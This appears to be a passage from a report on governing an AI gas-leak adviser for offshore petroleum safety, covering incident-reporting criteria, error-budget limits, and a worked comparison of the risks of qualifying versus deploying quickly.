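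Counts of accidents and near misses are less useful here. Since 1999, Havtil has tracked such events in its annual reports on risk in the petroleum industry. Lootz and colleagues criticise people who treat these counts as a complete measure of risk, because the counts give too little information about possible surprises in rare catastrophes. According to Havtil's *Annual Report 2025*, safety in the industry remained stable and high that year, and indicators of incidents with major-accident potential at onshore facilities were at their lowest recorded level. These industry-wide results cannot show whether a particular AI system has weakened a barrier that no accident has yet tested.

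#### Making a limit hold

An indicator protects the barrier only if people act when it passes a limit. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt it. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, bond losses tied to rising rates set off the run that brought the bank down. An oil company could do the same if, after a bad result, it decided that the leaks the adviser missed were too small to count.

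Site reliability engineering, a discipline developed by large technology companies, offers one way to make limits harder to ignore. Managers agree in advance how much an online service may fail. If the service exceeds this "error budget", the company delays new features. Leaders can often override the limit, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues conclude that the practice makes the argument over such decisions earlier and more formal, but does not remove the politics.

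The gas platform could adopt the same principle with a much stricter limit, because an online service can tolerate some outages, while a gas barrier exists to prevent deaths. Someone outside the project would have to approve any change to the limit of three missed leaks in 100, or to what counts as a miss.

### Reporting AI incidents

As of 2025, the petroleum industry had no criteria for reporting AI incidents, so a leak that the adviser missed but an operator caught in time might have gone unrecorded.

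A workable definition would include any event in which an AI system's output, failure or absence weakened a barrier or could have done so. For the adviser, that could mean:

- it rates a real leak as a false alarm, even if the operator catches the mistake
- an operator recognises a leak but dismisses it after reading the rating
- the adviser stops and the fallback does not start in time
- its behaviour changes without an approved update
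- someone uses it for a purpose the company has not approved.

The definition should not require a separate report for every wrong answer. In the earlier example, an adviser that rates 10,000 alarms a year misjudged 500 harmless alarms and five real leaks in its first year. If the company reported all 505 errors individually, the five missed leaks would be hard to notice. It could instead report missed leaks one by one and give the other errors as a monthly total.

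Schemes outside the industry do not fill this gap. The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which Lootz and colleagues describe as a way to follow trends and spot early signals. It relies on news reports, so it is unlikely to include a near miss in a control room. Public incident databases have the same weakness. The EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the duties for the high-risk systems listed in the Act do not apply until December 2027. Even then, a near miss that harmed nobody would generally not count as serious.

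Aviation and medicine have reporting systems that protect the people who use them. Kroll and colleagues argue that reporting a hazard has to be safe for the individual and have consequences for the organisation. An offshore scheme would need both, because even operators who fear no blame will eventually stop writing reports that never change the model or the staffing.

### Three approaches to the same adviser

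Ringstad and colleagues, the safety specialists at Equinor, want companies to include AI in the barrier analyses they already do. They acknowledge that some AI applications change in ways ordinary automation did not, so they call for controlled introduction and qualification throughout a system's life. DNV (2026) similarly considers established methods from safety-critical industries a robust starting point, but says that assuring an AI system once is not enough.

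The regulator's specialists put more weight on uncertainty. Since 2015, Norwegian petroleum regulations have defined risk as the consequences of an activity and the uncertainty associated with them. Lootz and colleagues argue that this definition matters especially for AI, because a low calculated probability can rest on weak knowledge. In its letter, Havtil cites an existing rule that companies must choose solutions that reduce uncertainty when they don't know enough about a solution's effects, and concludes that the precautionary principle must apply to AI.

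Kroll and colleagues focus more on how organisations use what they know. They identify six recurring problems in past disasters: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rushing, suppressing bad news, believing that safe components make a safe system, and habitually leaving responsibility with operators and users. They ask what use a voluntary test is if leaders routinely release products that fail it.

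Suppose the gas-leak adviser passes its 29 trials, but the company has almost no data on how large leaks behave in a storm. Under Ringstad and colleagues' approach, the company would add storms to the barrier analysis and keep testing. Under Havtil's approach, it might also choose a simpler model or restrict the adviser to calm weather until it knew more. Following Kroll and colleagues, it would ask whether the person who pointed out the missing data could stop the project.

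A company could do all of these, but the experience with Novos suggests that the last question deserves more attention than it usually gets. Equinor had a qualification plan but did not follow it. A better method would not have helped much unless somebody had the power to delay the contracts.

Appointing an official critic is not enough on its own. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect when their dissent was not genuine. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. A simpler exercise is the "premortem", in which a team imagines that a project has already failed and explains why, so that members can raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

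Kroll and colleagues selected disasters in which these weaknesses were present. They did not compare the organisations involved with similar ones that ignored bad news or rushed but had no disaster, so the cases cannot show how much each weakness raises the risk.

### Do these measures work, and what do they cost?

There is little direct evidence that this kind of control process prevents accidents involving AI. The best evidence about a specific tool is Equinor's simulator test, which led the company to drop its unreliable control-room assistant. This case shows that testing can keep an unreliable tool out of use, but not how often it does.

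Older evidence comes from safety programmes that did not involve AI. Lootz and colleagues report that indicators of major hazards on the Norwegian shelf improved from 1991 to 2023, and they attribute a significant part of the improvement to systematic learning from incidents. Their explanation is plausible because companies changed their maintenance, procedures and training after investigations. But equipment and regulations also changed over those decades, and there is no comparable industry without such learning to use as a comparison.

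The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme checks the quality of work on submarine hulls. According to Kroll and colleagues, the only submarine covered by the programme that has since been lost in an accident is USS *Scorpion*. The Navy had shortened its overhaul by leaving out safety-critical work. The loss fits the view that such programmes work when organisations follow them, but one case is weak evidence and the cause of the sinking remains disputed.

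Caution also carries a risk, because a useful tool can't prevent accidents until it is approved. Lootz and colleagues report that the chief executive of a major operating company on the Norwegian shelf said the biggest risk with AI is not using it. He was talking partly about competition, but he also wanted AI to monitor safety barriers. In Offshore magazine's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026), Equinor says that AI monitoring of more than 700 rotating machines has improved safety and made operations more stable. The company gives no measurement of the safety gain, so its account can't be used to calculate how much a delay would have reduced safety.

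An invented example shows what the comparison depends on. A company has ten platforms with five leaks a year in total, and operators without AI miss 10 percent of the leaks. A good AI adviser would reduce the miss rate to 5 percent, while a bad one would raise it to 20 percent and stay in use for three years before anyone noticed. The example assumes that qualification takes six months and always distinguishes a good adviser from a bad one.

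If there is a 20 percent chance that the adviser is bad, skipping qualification adds 0.3 missed leaks on average (15 leaks × 10 percentage points × 20 percent). Waiting six months for qualification adds only 0.1 (2.5 leaks × 5 percentage points × 80 percent), so qualification is the safer choice. If the chance were below about 8 percent, waiting would add more missed leaks than skipping qualification. But a company usually can't know this chance before testing, which is the strongest argument for the regulator's caution.

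The company can also lose less by waiting. During the six months, the adviser could rate real alarms without the operators seeing the ratings, which would reveal faults in the data at little risk. The company could then start using the adviser on one platform, with the second operator still in place, and wait for the results before using it on the other nine. This works only if the company has committed to evaluating the first platform before ordering the system for the rest.
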